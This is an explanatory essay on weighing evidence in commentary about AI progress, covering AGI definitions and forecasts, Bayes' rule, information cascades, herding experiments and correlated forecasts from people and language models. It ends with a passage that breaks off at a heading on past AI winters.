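# Telling evidence from hype and gloom in commentary on AI progress

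## What AI commentary claims, and what would count as evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that otherwise take human thought, such as translating, programming or recognising a face. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, most public discussion of AI has been about language models. A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, then train further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. A reasoning model is a language model also trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The extra steps use more computing power and help most in mathematics, programming and science. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

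Journalists, investors, academics and AI companies all publish opinions on how fast AI is improving, and the prevailing view has reversed several times since 2024. It soured in November 2026 along with the stock market. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reported that the tech-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10% in a week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. David Cahn, an early-stage investor, wrote in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026) that the fundamentals behind AI had never been stronger. Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* welcomed the plunge and argued that almost no one has any use for the most advanced models. These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because they mix claims about different things.

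### Capability, use and market value

Capability is what an AI system can do under stated test conditions. Use is how many people and firms employ AI, and for how much of their work. Market value is what investors will pay for the companies that build or supply it. An invented company that sells a model for reading invoices shows how the three can part:

| Year | Test invoices read correctly | Client firms | Market value |
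|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 2 | 90% | 900 | $12 billion |
| 3 | 88% | 2,000 | $7 billion |

In year 2 the company releases a better model and raises its price. Some clients leave, but the rest pay enough that investors bid up the shares. In year 3 it switches to a cheaper, slightly weaker model and halves the price. The number of clients more than doubles, but rivals cut their prices too, and the shares fall because investors decide that nobody in the trade will earn much. A columnist who followed only the share price would report that invoice-reading AI boomed in year 2 and failed in year 3, even though the most firms were using it in year 3.

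The real figures of November 2026 diverged in a similar way, with share prices falling while revenue and earnings forecasts rose. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure of a year earlier, yet its shares fell 23% in the week of the sell-off, as Croucher notes. At the chip designer AMD, analysts had raised expected earnings for the next twelve months by 23% since the end of September while the share price fell 31%, according to Mint's *AI stocks look cheap, but skeptics say it's a mirage*. That took AMD's share price from 44 times expected earnings to 25 times.

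Croucher interprets the fall as a reaction to how companies finance AI, because interest rates were high and still rising, and most of the large cloud providers were spending more cash than their operations brought in. Hindustan Times' *How much more air can come out of the AI trade?* focuses more on who will profit. It cites Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who had pointed out that analysts expected the technology companies selling AI to double their operating cash flow between 2025 and 2028, while the analysts covering their customers expected nothing comparable. Neither account relies on a test of what any model can do.

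Cahn rightly separates share prices from technical progress, but his evidence for that progress is weaker. It includes a hardware engineering demonstration he attended and data that he says reach early-stage investors six months to a year before they reach the market. Readers can't check either, and as an investor in young companies, Cahn has a stake in whether the progress is real.

The Truthdig article has the opposite trouble. Its evidence is public and bears on a real problem, but the conclusion runs past it. Leading American models cost up to $40 per million output tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), while one Chinese model would write some 75 twenty-page papers for 47 cents. That is a reason to doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent AI developers, will earn what their investors hoped. It is no reason to think AI useless. If good models are that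 cheap, more people can afford to use them. (The article took its general price ranges from Gemini, Google's AI model.)

A capability can also exist for years before people widely use it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate the date when a capability first exists from the date when people widely use it and the date when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and the researchers then checked it. American factories took up electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the old lag may not repeat. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore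 both be right.

Benchmarks fall on the capability side of this divide. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

### Forecasts, timelines and the meaning of AGI

A forecast is a statement about a future outcome. A probabilistic forecast attaches a probability to each possible outcome. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022), a set of lecture slides, contrasts "It will rain tomorrow" with a 60% probability of rain and a 40% probability of none. The numbers matter because words such as "likely" have no agreed numerical meaning, so a writer who uses them can later claim to have meant almost any probability.

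In AI commentary, a timeline is a forecast of when a named level of AI will arrive, and an informative one gives probabilities for a range of dates. The online platform Metaculus combines its users' forecasts of when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. In late October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027, with a range from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The early end of that range had already passed, perhaps because some forecasters thought an existing system qualified or because others had not revised old answers. A headline that gave only "2027" would leave out both the range and this problem with it.

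The named level is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. No exact definition satisfies everyone. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites commentators who deny that AGI is possible, but also cites Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, as suggesting that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, the two sides of the debate largely agreed about what the model had done, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). They disagreed about whether to call it general intelligence, which further tests of the model could not have settled.

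Definitions also move dates. Metaculus built its easier test, which it set out in an early wording of the question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, from tasks that a typical college-educated person could complete. One system must:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart, at the level of a particular prize;
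- score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, uses an economic definition instead. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, with a median year of 2050 if they do.

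The gap between 2027 and 2050 is partly due to different definitions. Metaculus's covers four tests, while the institute's covers whole occupations, compares AI with excellent professionals and limits cost. The condition attached to 2050 widens the gap further. If one treats the medians as a single person's forecast, the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%, so an even chance comes after 2050.

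Some of the gap may arise because different people answered those two questions. Two Metaculus questions allow a cleaner comparison within the same crowd. On the same day in October 2026, Metaculus also showed a median of 8 November 2030 for its stricter question, on the "first general AI system", three years later than the median for its easier one. According to the copy on Longterm Wiki, the stricter question requires general robotic abilities and a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to identify the machine.

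Researchers' answers vary much more. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires deployment as well as capability, but they also list the gap as a framing effect, where answers change with the wording of a question. Their own report defines high-level machine intelligence in one place as outperforming humans at every task and in another as doing most professions as well as a typical human, which are very different standards. Readers need to know how the question was worded to make much use of a claim like "experts say 2047".

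Not every definition of AGI helps predict when it will arrive. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten equally weighted components and scores models on each, using tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Those scores aren't enough to predict when a model will reach 100%, because the models of the time did well on knowledge but very badly on storing long-term memories, and the overall score doesn't indicate how long the weak parts will take to fix.

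### Bayes' rule in odds form

Once a claim has a definition and a probability, there is an exact rule for how far a new observation should change that probability. It is easiest to state in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 40% means odds of 40 to 60, or 2/3. Bayes' rule then reads:

> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

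The prior odds are the claim's odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are its odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* gives the same formula for any two rival claims, which is useful when the alternative to "progress is speeding up" is more specific than "progress is not speeding up".

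Suppose a reader gives a 40% probability to the claim that some model will pass a certain hard test by the end of next year. A new model then does well on an easier version. The reader judges that this result had a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 2/3 by 1.5 gives even odds, so the reader should now give the claim a 50% probability.

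As DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby explain, the strength of a piece of evidence depends only on how many times more likely it is under one hypothesis than the other, not on how likely it is in itself. If the two chances in the example had been 0.6% and 0.4%, the result would have been a hundred times rarer and would have made far bigger headlines, but the reader should still have moved from 40% to 50%. If an observation is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, this ratio is 1 and nobody should change their estimate.

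The MIT slides include an example from the physicist David MacKay in which a blood match that seems to incriminate a suspect counts slightly in his favour. Two people left blood at a crime scene, one of type O and one of type AB. In the population, 60% have type O and 1% have type AB. The suspect, Oliver, has type O. If he was there, the chance that the other person had type AB is 1%. If two unknown people were there instead, the chance of one O and one AB is 2 × 60% × 1%, or 1.2%. The ratio of the first probability to the second is about 0.83, and a ratio below 1 favours Oliver. For a suspect with type AB, the same calculation gives a ratio of 50.

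AI news often reports events that would be likely whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. Sarma and colleagues recount that four leading companies released major models between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and each briefly claimed the top place on capability benchmarks. With releases that frequent, a new model was close to certain to take first place either way, so its doing so was almost no evidence of a speedup or a slowdown. The size of the improvement could be better evidence, because a large jump is more probable if progress is speeding up.

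The ratio also depends on which claim is being tested. A steep fall in Nvidia's shares is a good deal more likely if AI companies will earn less than investors had hoped than if they won't. For the claim that models will soon stop improving, the ratio looks much closer to 1, since high interest rates and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive that month could have pushed the shares down whether or not models were about to stop improving. It may not be exactly 1, because falling share prices can make it harder to pay for the next round of models. Two careful people may judge these ratios differently, but writing the numbers down at least shows where they disagree.

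Strong evidence can leave a claim improbable. In another of MIT OpenCourseWare's examples, certain eye problems are ten times as common in people with Marfan's syndrome, a rare genetic disease, as in everyone else. But only one person in 15,000 has the disease, so a patient with the eye problems has only about a 0.07% chance of having it. A second sign, nine times as common in people with the disease, raises the chance to about 0.6%. Multiplying the ratios in this way is valid only if the signs are independent of each other, both among people with the disease and among people without it. Ten articles that all rely on one benchmark result are not independent, so they count as one piece of evidence.

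### Justified and unjustified changes of mood

The same arithmetic applies to a change in the general mood. The reader who started at 40% and met evidence with a ratio of 1.5 is justified in moving to 50%. Moving to 70% would require a ratio of 3.5, so only ten of those thirty points rest on the evidence, and the other twenty rest on something else. Staying at 40% would also be a mistake, whether out of stubborn pessimism or stubborn optimism.

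When many people change their minds in the same month, they may be herding, which means adopting a view because others hold it, or they may equally be reading the same news. The New York Fed (2015) made this point about financial markets. Earlier studies had found that traders' decisions bunched together and took this for herd behaviour, but decisions also bunch when traders each react to the same public announcement.

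Forecasts of AGI moved together in 2026. On 20 June, the Metaculus medians were 23 June 2028 for its easier question and February 2033 for its stricter one. By late October, the first had moved more than nine months earlier and the second more than two years earlier. Forecasters could have responded independently to evidence from new models. Copying could also have contributed. An early version of the question page advised users to check the community's forecast after making their own and, if they were outliers, to ask whether they had overlooked something. That is sensible advice for one person, but when many people follow it, they can start an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices and stop adding what they know themselves. Separating the two explanations would require a record of who moved first and what each forecaster had seen by then, which the medians don't provide.

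## How a few observations become a general opinion

An information cascade can start even among people who all reason correctly from what they know, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They modelled people who decide in turn whether to adopt something, each seeing what earlier people chose but not the information behind those choices. Banerjee (1992) independently reached a similar result in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*.

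### A cascade, person by person

Suppose columnists take turns, one a day, to judge whether a new chatbot is a real advance. Each starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is. Each tries the chatbot in private, and a trial gives the right answer 70% of the time. The columnists can read earlier verdicts but can't see the trials behind them. A columnist whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

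Ana writes first. She has only her own trial to go on, so her verdict reveals its result. If she praises the chatbot and Ben's trial was also favourable, he praises it too. If she praises it but his trial was unfavourable, the two results cancel out, and he tosses a coin to decide his verdict.

Carla reads both columns. If Ana and Ben disagreed, their trials cancel and Carla relies on her own, as Ana did. If both praised the chatbot, Carla should praise it too, whatever her own trial showed. Ana's verdict multiplies the odds that the chatbot is a real advance by 70/30, or 2.33. Ben's carries less weight because it may have come from the coin. After Ana's praise, he would praise a real advance 85% of the time and a dud 65% of the time, a ratio of 1.31. Together the two verdicts raise the probability of a real advance from 50% to 75%, and an unfavourable trial of Carla's own would lower it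 only to 57%.

Dev knows that Carla would have written the same column whatever her own trial had shown, so he learns nothing from it. He has the same evidence she had and makes the same decision, and so does everyone after him. From Carla onward, no writer's verdict depends on their own trial, which is how Bikhchandani and colleagues define a cascade.

Whether the cascade is right depends on luck at the start. If the chatbot really is an advance, the first two columns can turn out as follows:

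| After two columns | How it happens | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both praise it | Two favourable trials (49%), or a favourable one for Ana, an unfavourable one for Ben and a coin that lands on praise (10.5%) | 59.5% |
| Both dismiss it | Two unfavourable trials (9%), or an unfavourable one for Ana, a favourable one for Ben and a coin that lands on dismissal (10.5%) | 19.5% |
| They disagree | Opposite trials, and a coin that lands on Ben's own result | 21% |

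After a disagreement, the next two columnists start afresh with the same chances. The chance that the queue eventually settles on the wrong verdict is therefore 19.5/(19.5 + 59.5), or 24.7%. For trials of accuracy *p*, the general formula is:

> chance of a wrong cascade = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

A columnist who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so an endless queue of columnists does only about five points better than one. If eleven of them instead voted without reading each other, the majority would be wrong about 8% of the time. The comparison looks similar at other levels of accuracy:

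| Accuracy of one trial | One person wrong | Cascade wrong | Majority of 11 independent votes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 0.03% |

These cascade figures assume that people with balanced evidence flip a coin. If they trusted their own trial instead, Ben's verdict would always reveal his result, and at 70% accuracy the chance of a wrong cascade would drop to about 16%. Cascades start early under either rule. With the coin flip, the chance that ten columnists write without starting a cascade is about 0.04%.

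Banerjee's best-known example shows how much information a cascade can waste. A hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants, and everyone knows beforehand that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine of them have private tips in favour of B, but the first to choose has a tip in favour of A and picks it. The second person's tip cancels the first, so she goes by the 51% and also picks A. Everyone else does the same, although the hundred tips together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have known about it and chosen B, and so would the rest. Her choice was sensible for her, but it kept everyone after her from using what she knew, a loss Banerjee calls a "herd externality".

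A group can be wrong more often when its first speaker is slightly better informed than the rest. If Ana's trial were right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Ben would always follow her. The whole queue's opinion would then depend on her trial alone, and it would be wrong 29% of the time instead of 25%. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone after Ben would do better if the first speaker were slightly worse informed than the rest, because Ben would then use his own judgement. This matters when the first person to comment on an AI model is a famous researcher.

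### Why a settled opinion can reverse

In the columnists' cascade, columns after the second add no evidence. Even if a thousand columnists have praised the chatbot, a reader who understands how they reached their verdicts should still put the chance that it is a real advance at 75%. A little new information can overturn the consensus.

Suppose an institute then publishes an unfavourable test that is right only 65% of the time, which makes it less reliable than one columnist's private trial. The probability falls from 75% to 62%. A columnist whose own trial is unfavourable now puts it at 41% and dismisses the chatbot, while one with a favourable trial still praises it, so private trials affect verdicts again. If the next two columnists both dismiss the chatbot, everyone after them will too, and one mediocre public test and two private trials will have turned unanimous praise into unanimous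 dismissal. Even a public test with 57% accuracy would have been enough to make columnists consult their own trials again.

A quick reversal, such as the one after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, may therefore mean only that the earlier consensus rested on very little evidence. It needn't mean that much new evidence arrived or that people reacted irrationally. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this kind of consensus with conformity that arises because dissenters are punished or people want to fit in, which gets harder to break as more people join.

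Regular public evidence makes a lasting mistake less likely. In their calculations for signals that are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time without any public information. One public signal per thousand people, on average, raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. Early and unreliable information is riskier, because it can set off a fad. Their example is oat bran, which became popular after reports that it lowered cholesterol and fell out of favour after a contrary study. A later study found it moderately effective.

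Some reversals have good reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village. Between 1945 and 1947, the share planting a new hybrid rose from none to 60%, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. Two years later the share was down to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a mistaken cascade may have corrected itself, but the growers had also learned from eating the crop. The yield was as good as ever, so it would have been a mistake to infer from the fall in use that the seed had become less productive.

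The model also suggests how to avoid cascades. The columnists got stuck because they published only "advance" or "no advance". If Ben had written that he was at exactly 50%, Carla could have worked out what his trial showed. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by the economist In Ho Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. A stated probability therefore gives readers more information than a verdict does. Publishing the trial itself helps even more, because a long enough run of contrary results would then change everyone's mind.

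### Experiments on following others

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the cascade model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). In the simpler of their two versions, the experimenters secretly chose one of two urns, one holding two light balls and one dark, the other two dark and one light. Participants took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back, and announcing a guess about which urn it was, and they earned money for being right. A single ball pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. Across both versions, the early guesses made a cascade possible in 122 rounds, and one formed in 87 of them (71%). In the other 35, somebody departed from the pattern, which is more independence than the theory predicts.

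In *Information Cascades* (2001), Hung and Plott repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded participants for agreeing with others, with the aim of reflecting proceedings in which people have a reason to make their reports match. Substantial cascades formed in that version too.

Nobody can influence the right answer in an urn experiment, but a song's success depends much more on other people. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group at random into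 eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, so that they could watch the same market develop eight times.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose alone. The worlds also differed in which songs succeeded. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of placing them randomly on a grid. Quality, measured by a song's popularity among people who chose alone, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. To someone who saw only one world, the winners would have looked like obvious favourites afterward.

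In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking of songs. Most songs that participants falsely believed to be popular then became popular. The reversal didn't last across the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered.

Commentary about AI resembles both kinds of experiment. Whether a model can solve a set of mathematics problems is like the colour of the balls, since talk cannot change it. A firm's choice of which model to try, or an investor's choice of which company to fund, is more like the songs. A company with a reputation for leading the field can attract the money and staff that later make the reputation true, although it may lose that reputation if its product is weak.

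Neither experiment shows whether an average estimate gets worse when people see each other's answers. Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested that in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate Swiss geographical facts and crime statistics, five times in a row for each question. Some students saw none of the others' answers, some saw the average, and some saw every answer. Among students who saw the others' answers or their average, estimates moved closer together and confidence rose, but the group's average did not become much more accurate.

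The psychologist Simon Farrell objected that the typical student's own estimate had improved. Lorenz and colleagues replied that individuals can improve while the group loses diversity. A later experiment by Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) challenged the general conclusion more strongly. When participants exchanged estimates in networks where everyone had equally many contacts, the group's average became more accurate because the people who were furthest off tended to revise the most. In networks built around one central person, the average moved toward that person's estimate, which could make it more or less accurate. Reading other people's forecasts can therefore improve a reader's own, but it is a mistake to treat the resulting agreement as new confirmation.

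### Counting the same evidence more than once

It is easy to forget that several articles about one benchmark report are a single piece of evidence. Take again a reader who gives a claim a 40% probability and meets a report with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which justifies a move to 50%. If five articles cover the report and the reader treats each as separate evidence with the same ratio, the odds become:

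> 2/3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 5.06, or a probability of about 84%

The extra 34 points come from repetition alone. The same mistake also exaggerates bad news. If five articles covered one disappointing result with a likelihood ratio of 2/3, the same reader would drop from 40% to 8%, although the result justifies a drop only to 31%.

An article can still add evidence if its author ran new tests or found a fault in the report. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more probable the new findings are if the claim is true than if it is false, given what the reader already knows from the report.

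Repetition is harder to notice in conversation, because the same opinion comes back from different people. In a 2003 paper, *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions*, Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel called failing to allow for this repetition "persuasion bias". Suppose a columnist thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will transform some industry within ten years, ten of her readers think 30%, and all eleven have equally good information. If they pooled their opinions once, with equal weight, they would settle at about 35%.

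Suppose instead that they talk every week. Each reader moves to the midpoint between his own view and the columnist's, and she moves to the average of all eleven. After the first week, the readers' views already contain hers, so when she averages them she is partly counting her own view again. The readers likewise hear their own views back from her. If everyone keeps treating each week's views as new information, the group settles at about 48%. The columnist had one-eleventh of the information, but her first opinion makes up more than a third of the final one because she is so well connected.

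DeMarzo and colleagues also found that when people who talk in this way still disagree, each person's position on one subject comes to predict their position on the others, even if the subjects are separate. This may partly explain why commentators who expect models to stop improving so often also expect AI companies' shares to fall and firms to give up on AI, although each of these could happen without the others.

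### How many opinions a crowd is worth

When opinions share sources, a formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how many independent ones they amount to. Take *n* forecasters who are equally accurate, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. A correlation of 0 means that one forecaster's error gives no clue to another's, while 1 means that they all make the same error. The effective number of opinions is then:

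> *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how widely the average scatters around its expected value. If *n* forecasters make independent errors with equal variance, the variance of their average is one forecaster's variance divided by *n*. If each pair of errors has correlation *r*, this result is multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The effective number is how many independent forecasters would produce an average with the same variance.

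Twenty forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent ones. Adding more would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, which here is 2. At a correlation of 0.1, twenty forecasters would count as about seven. Adding one forecaster with different sources therefore often improves the average more than adding ten who read the same newsletters.

The formula concerns forecasters' errors, which can't be inferred from agreement alone. Twenty people may agree because they copied one another or because the answer is obvious. The formula also leaves out any bias that everybody shares, such as a habit of expecting all technology to arrive sooner than it does. Averaging doesn't remove that bias, even if the forecasters are otherwise independent.

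### What people gain from agreeing or from standing out

Columnists in the cascade model want only to be right, but real forecasters also care about their careers. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, describes managers who want an employer to think them able. Able managers tend to agree because their information reflects the same facts, while poor managers' information is noise. Nobody knows which managers are able, so a manager who contradicts a colleague risks looking like a poor one. A mistake that everybody made does less damage to a reputation. Banerjee notes that this kind of herding can happen with only two people, whereas his own model needs more people before anything goes wrong.

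Other rewards lead forecasters to publish different predictions even when they agree. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), by David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum, describes one such case, in which employers pay forecasters partly for the publicity they earn by being right. Suppose ten forecasters agree that an AI system has a 60% chance of first passing some test in 2027, a 30% chance in 2028 and a 10% chance later. Those who name the right period will split a prize. If all ten say 2027, each can expect 6% of the prize on average, while one who switches to 2028 can expect 30%. Forecasters gain by switching until six say 2027, three say 2028 and one says later, when each can expect 10%. A reader would think the ten disagree, though they all still hold the same beliefs.

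Laster and colleagues compared their theory with twenty years of published forecasts of American economic growth. The average forecast was more accurate than nearly every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters repeatedly differed from it by a wide margin. The size of that margin varied with the kind of firm they worked for, as the theory predicted. A bold forecast may therefore come from unusual information or from unusual rewards, and readers can't tell which from the forecast alone.

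Both pressures probably affect commentary about AI. The head of a lab that needs investors and recruits benefits from claiming that progress is fast, and perhaps also from claiming that the lab's products are dangerously powerful. A well-known critic whose audience expects to hear that AI has stalled risks losing that audience by conceding too much. Journalists and editors attract readers more reliably with stories about a breakthrough or a collapse than with stories about a small improvement.

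The claims may still be true, but this changes what a reader can learn from them. Suppose the head of an AI company would have a 95% chance of announcing that progress was speeding up if it were, and an 80% chance if it weren't. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 95/80, or about 1.2, which should move a reader who thought a speed-up 40% likely to only 44%. If the same person instead admitted that progress was not speeding up, the ratio would be 5/20, and the reader should drop to 14%. Likewise, a sceptic's concession that a model is much better than expected is stronger evidence than a sceptic's prediction of another collapse.

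### Where AI timelines come from

In October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Sam Clarke applied the worry about copied opinions to AI timelines in a post on an effective altruism forum, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. He argued that many people offered a date but few had worked it out themselves. He suspected that people were treating each other's dates as independent when their information all came from perhaps the same ten people, though he gave that number only as an illustration and offered no count. If he was right, people would be too confident in their dates, and groups of friends would settle on similar ones for no good reason. He suggested that anyone who gives a date should say whose view it rests on.

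One commenter on the post argued that people often mistake deference for reasoning. Someone who hears "AI is a certain number of years away, for these technical reasons" may think they are weighing the reasons when they are trusting the speaker, who may have left out the counterarguments. Another commenter warned against "anti-deference", in which a community treats a forecast from an unpopular critic, such as the psychologist Gary Marcus, as a reason to believe the opposite. This is no more independent than copying the critic, because the critic's view still determines the answer.

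A commenter also remembered asking around in 2018, when more than a dozen people were saying that AI would soon reach a particular milestone. Those who gave a reason said that clever people they trusted believed it. The belief turned out to have come from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. As the commenter recalled, AI did reach the milestone about a year later, but the dozen people had added nothing to what Hassabis knew.

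In October 2022, Clarke also surveyed 91 readers of the effective altruism forum and LessWrong, a related site, asking whose views on timelines they relied on most, second most and third most. The results appeared in March 2023. The two most common answers were the respondent's own independent view and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need. Each came up at least twice as often as any of the rest. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who had all written about the risks of advanced AI. Many other people received few mentions each.

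Even these names overstate the variety of views. The survey's organisers also grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together, along with Cotra's report, because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. But respondents named more people than Clarke had expected, and many claimed to have views of their own.

The survey doesn't settle whether everyone else got their dates from ten people. Its 91 respondents chose to take part, and saying that you think for yourself is flattering on those forums. It was also unclear how much work a person had to do before their view counted as independent. The survey didn't trace where the people named got their own dates, so two of them could have taken theirs from a third. Still, it is unusually direct evidence of whom people in this debate trusted, and it shows that a few people had far more influence than the rest. It was taken before GPT-4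 came out, and the list of names may look quite different now.

### Language models as forecasters

A commentator can also ask chatbots for forecasts, and asking three may feel like consulting three experts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested how different their answers are by giving three language models 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with known outcomes. The models were GPT-4o, a version of Claude Sonnet, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after he removed the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

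Spiro concludes that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. The formula above gives 1.2 for three models and 1.3 for an unlimited number. By either figure, averaging their forecasts would do little to reduce error.

The correlation between the models' errors doesn't show that the models think alike. Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Since the outcome is the same for every model, it pushes all their errors in the same direction. If two people independently picked random probabilities between 40% and 60% for questions that came out yes half the time, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99. Spiro compares the models' correlation with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but he takes that range from earlier research, not from the same questions.

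His clearer evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A person who consulted all three would still get an estimate that was too high. The models may have learned some of this from people. Before ChatGPT, Metaculus users overestimated most in roughly the same subjects as the models did, and on technology questions both were too high by 25 points. But this comparison covers only five subjects, and only sixteen of the questions were about technology.

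Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and compared the community's forecasts from just before that month with those from early February 2023. The forecasts had moved toward the language models' answers, but they had also moved toward what eventually happened, which explained most of the change. The remaining shift toward the models' answers was small enough to be chance, though the test would have detected an effect of that size only 23% of the time. The test also covers only about the first two months after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how much forecasters rely on chatbots in 2026.

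### Whether to defer to an average

Ignoring other people's opinions and reasoning alone because those opinions are so entangled would usually be a mistake. Nobody has time to study every question, and a forecaster who works on AI full-time will know things that an outsider doesn't. Almost all of the professional economists in Laster and colleagues' study did worse than the average of the group's forecasts. In the columnists' example, even a cascade was right slightly more often than one person alone.

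A common objection to relying on average forecasts is that an average is only as good as the individual judgements in it. Readers also have to choose between averages, and the published ones for when AGI will arrive are decades apart, partly because their definitions of AGI differ. Choosing the AI researchers' forecast over the Metaculus one already involves a judgement about who knows best.

Too much deference also makes an average slow to reflect new evidence. Suppose 20 people study a question and their median forecast is 40%. Another 80 copy that figure. A new result then persuades the original 20 to move to 60%. The median of all 100 stays at 40% until the copiers update their forecasts, so an observer would wrongly conclude that the result had changed no one's mind. When the copiers do update, the median jumps to 60%, and the result seems to have persuaded 100 people when only 20 examined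 the evidence. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces the delay but doesn't show which forecasts are copies.

These arguments conflict less if a person keeps one estimate based on their own examination of the evidence and another that also takes other people's views into account. The second is usually better for making decisions about a career or an investment. Other people need the first, because only it adds to the information they already have. Someone who hasn't examined the evidence has no estimate of the first kind to share, but can still say whose forecast they are using so that nobody counts it twice.

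## Past AI booms and winters, and what ended each

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI after progress falls short of expectations. Histories usually count two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 2000, with several smaller setbacks around them. Each time, funders decided that researchers had promised too much. In hindsight, the funders were mostly right about the following ten years but often wrong about what came later.

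### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

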